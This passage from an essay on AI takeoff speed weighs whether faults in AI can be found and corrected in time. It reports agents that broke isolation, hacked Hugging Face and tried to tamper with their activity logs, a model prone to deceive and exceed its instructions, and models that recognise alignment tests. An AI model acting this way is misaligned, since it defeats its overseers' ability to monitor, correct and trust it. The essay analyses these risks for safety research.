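Only the failure in France depended directly on speed. A slow takeoff can still give people more time to look for hidden faults and to check irreversible decisions, but it doesn't remove either problem. If a fault appears only when an AI is capable enough to get away with misbehaving, engineers could study a weaker version for ten years without seeing it. And if each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of causing permanent disaster, twelve generations have a combined chance of 11%, whether they take one year or twelve, unless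 people use the extra time to make each generation safer.

Takeoff speed matters more when the danger comes from many separate failures combined. Carlsmith describes two AI systems that escape from their developers without coordinating. If the escapes happen six months apart, people may regain full control of one system before they have to deal with the other, but if they happen within days of each other, people face both at once.

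### Weaker systems may reveal faults first

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that there will be a critical try but expects people to learn a great deal before it. Researchers can build small models with deliberate faults and test repairs on them. They also train AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so a system need not go from a safe level of capability to a dangerous one without training in between. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whom a reader quotes under *Irretrievability*, says that AIs may try to deceive people "before they are able to competently deceive us".

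Yudkowsky replies that many faults won't appear at safe levels of capability, or will return after an early repair. He roughly estimates that if AI starts to deceive people about its faults about halfway through the natural order of alignment problems, about half of the problems will first appear after that point. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that they are in serious trouble anyway if they fail to solve it, and that solving it would let them see the later problems and work on those too.

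An incident in July 2026 supports both sides. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their activity.

The agents were not capable enough to do large-scale permanent damage, and METR published an independent investigation in August. People therefore learned within weeks that agents could cooperate against their instructions and try to hide what they had done. This is the kind of early warning Christiano expected. But OpenAI's precautions had not prevented the break-in, and if the agents had falsified the records, the investigation would have been much harder.

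Knowing about a fault is also not enough to correct it. In September, two months after the break-in, OpenAI found that its new model GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely than earlier models to go beyond what it was supposed to do. The two cases may have had different causes, and OpenAI may have started training GPT-6.1 before July, but the company had evidently not solved the general problem of keeping its models within their instructions.

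There may also be too many warnings to investigate properly. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Examining 20,000 incidents at an hour each would take about ten person-years, and many incidents would presumably need more than an hour.

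### When AI suspects a test

Early warnings are less reliable if an AI behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano, in a series of public lectures in Toronto in November, said AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator wants. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

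An AI that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would outside the test, but a good result becomes weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious fault and the rest always pass a safety test. If the faulty models also always pass because they recognize the test, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being faulty.

| Share of faulty models that the test catches | Chance that a model which passes is faulty |
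|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| None | 10% |

In the bottom row, developers learn nothing from the test. Repeating it wouldn't help if a faulty model recognized it every time. Researchers would need tests that the model can't tell apart from ordinary work, or ways to examine what happens inside the model.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers use several safeguards to detect a misaligned model and then correct course, even if they have already begun using it. They wouldn't need to align the model perfectly at the first attempt. But the strategy works only if at least one safeguard detects the misalignment in time, and a model that suspects it is being tested could weaken several of them at once.

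Whether people can learn from weaker systems is therefore a question of degree. One reader of *Irretrievability* objected that the essay shows a test can differ from the real situation, but not how many lessons would carry over. The break-in and the UK institute's results don't settle this, but they make it harder to argue that faults will stay completely hidden until AI is extremely capable, or that ordinary tests will reveal them all.

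### Faster repairs with help from AI

Christiano also argued in 2022 that AI would speed up safety research along with other AI research, and that by the time it could double the overall pace of progress, it should be able to greatly accelerate alignment work. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic, at least, has roughly reached that point.

Error correction would keep up with capability growth if both accelerated equally. If AI made everything ten times as fast, a seven-month doubling time for capability would fall to about three weeks and a three-month repair to about nine days, so capability would still grow by a third during the repair. But if one of those three months were spent waiting, perhaps for a rare fault to appear in use, only the other two could shrink. The repair would then take 1.2 months, and capability would grow about 3.3-fold in that time.

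The balance between attack and defense varies by field. Chan and colleagues expect attackers and defenders in computer security to speed up together, since most of the work is digital. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

Relying on AI to check AI is also a problem, because a faulty system could deliberately pass its fault on to its successors. Chan and colleagues say that using AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem, and that people who no longer do the research may lose the skill to notice mistakes in it. Christiano argued in 2022 that checking research is usually much easier than producing it. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from using AI for safety research, but a faulty AI may also be good at producing work whose mistakes are hard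 to find.

Christiano now sounds less confident. In a November interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, which would leave people little time to check it.

### Stopping between generations

Developers can also cancel a release when a model fails its tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. It had expected to release GPT-6.1 in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not.

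Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped Astra 6.1 because it was more prone than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI had also recently paused work on other models over similar concerns. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is good evidence that a company can find a serious fault, give up a planned release and still have a new model ready within about two months. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, capability grows by roughly half in that time, whereas it would grow about 400-fold if it doubled every week. So the case shows that correction can work at 2026's pace, but it doesn't show that correction would work in a much faster takeoff. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI removed the cause of the deception or only stopped the tests from detecting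 it.

Canceling a release protects customers, but the company can keep using the model internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also internal. During a takeoff driven by AI research, the most important use of a new model would be to help build the next one, so a pause would have to cover that work.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A company that fears losing its lead may not stop the next time. Yudkowsky objects more broadly that if one developer refuses to build a dangerous system, others will be able to build it later. He guesses that about five more will have the means within two years. In his view, an agreement among all the large developers would only extend the time available, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere.

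### Christiano's call for a pause

Christiano, who once argued for a slow takeoff in the economic sense, now considers an AI takeover possible within a year. In Patel's interview, he puts the risk nearer to 10% than 1%, and says it would be much higher if developers proceeded at full speed. He gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports his estimate of a nearly 50% chance of takeover within three years if companies take no active steps to prevent it.

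Christiano offered these personal judgments as a private citizen, though he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) describes some of what changed his mind, including the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that, apart from the timing, the danger Christiano describes closely resembles what Christiano might have described a decade earlier. Someone can consistently expect both gradual progress and a dangerous year, because a year can contain many small steps.

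Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, mainly because of the risk of theft. He thinks companies may lose control of their systems partway through an intelligence explosion and will then need to slow down. But if their security is poor, a rival could steal the models or the methods and carry on. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gotten inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants the pause to last until developers have fixed their security, which would take months, possibly six to twelve.

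Better security would make it easier to stop later, but it wouldn't reveal hidden faults. Companies would also have to use the pause to look for those. Christiano admits that few people share his view, though he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against treating superintelligence that year as the most likely outcome, but he has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well if it did arrive.

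### Reasons to expect more time

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that the evidence contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion. El Louadi writes that no AI had shown sustained self-improvement, that people had invented every major new design, and that performance had risen smoothly as companies spent more on compute. The paper also claims that standard safety techniques were reducing catastrophic failures every year.

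Events in 2026, including the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, have weakened this case. The Hugging Face break-in also makes it harder to say that ordinary techniques are enough to keep AI safe. El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed a loop that keeps accelerating without more people or chips, but progress can be smooth and still be fast.

Other skeptics expect AI progress to slow around human level. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out that developers have plenty of human examples to train on, which makes it easier to reach human ability than to exceed it. AI's skills are also very uneven. It may beat experts at a task while making foolish mistakes, and genius requires many skills at once. Human examples are not a firm limit where a computer can check the answers, as Go and mathematics show, so this argument is stronger for other kinds of work.

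Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who had underestimated Anthropic's speedup for 2026, has a later forecast than Christiano's. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031 and to do every job better than any human in about 2033. But he thinks the second step would probably come less than a year after the first. His dates are further apart than that because he is uncertain when each step will come. If he is right, people will have more years to prepare for a takeoff, but not much more time once it starts.

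### Proposals to keep correction possible

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company that builds a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also wants outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

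Even if training and research took no time, a 90-day wait would limit this loop to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Ord's result on generation times implies that either wait would also prevent growth from becoming infinite by a fixed date. A three-month correction cycle would just fit within 90 days, but not within 60. However, the rule doesn't limit how much each model can improve on the last. It also needs a definition of "much stronger", or companies could avoid the wait by making many smaller improvements.

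Ord suggests several restrictions that could fill this gap, including a monthly limit on capability growth and compulsory pauses at chosen levels. A limit of 10% a month, which is close to doubling every seven months, would allow capability to grow by about a third during a three-month repair (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Such a limit would need a measure that companies couldn't easily manipulate, and the size of the jump at Claude Mythos Preview depended heavily on the choice of tests.

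Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times would be easier to adopt, because companies already know how long their training runs take. Governments could use the reports to see whether the time available for repairs was shrinking, though reporting wouldn't slow anything down by itself. Companies could also report how long their correction cycles take.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report incidents involving their internal systems and explain how they supervise AI that does research. Governments could use these reports to decide when to slow or stop the work. Governments would have to prepare the rules in advance, since ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun.

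A fixed wait may end before anyone has solved the problem. Rodriguez and Cox describe an alternative called "Plan A", a scenario from *AI 2027* lead author Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, countries restrict compute to limit growth to one doubling a year. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI that performs as well as the best human experts but is faster and cheaper, and they can extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, though not in three months, and doesn't expect people to solve it in time.
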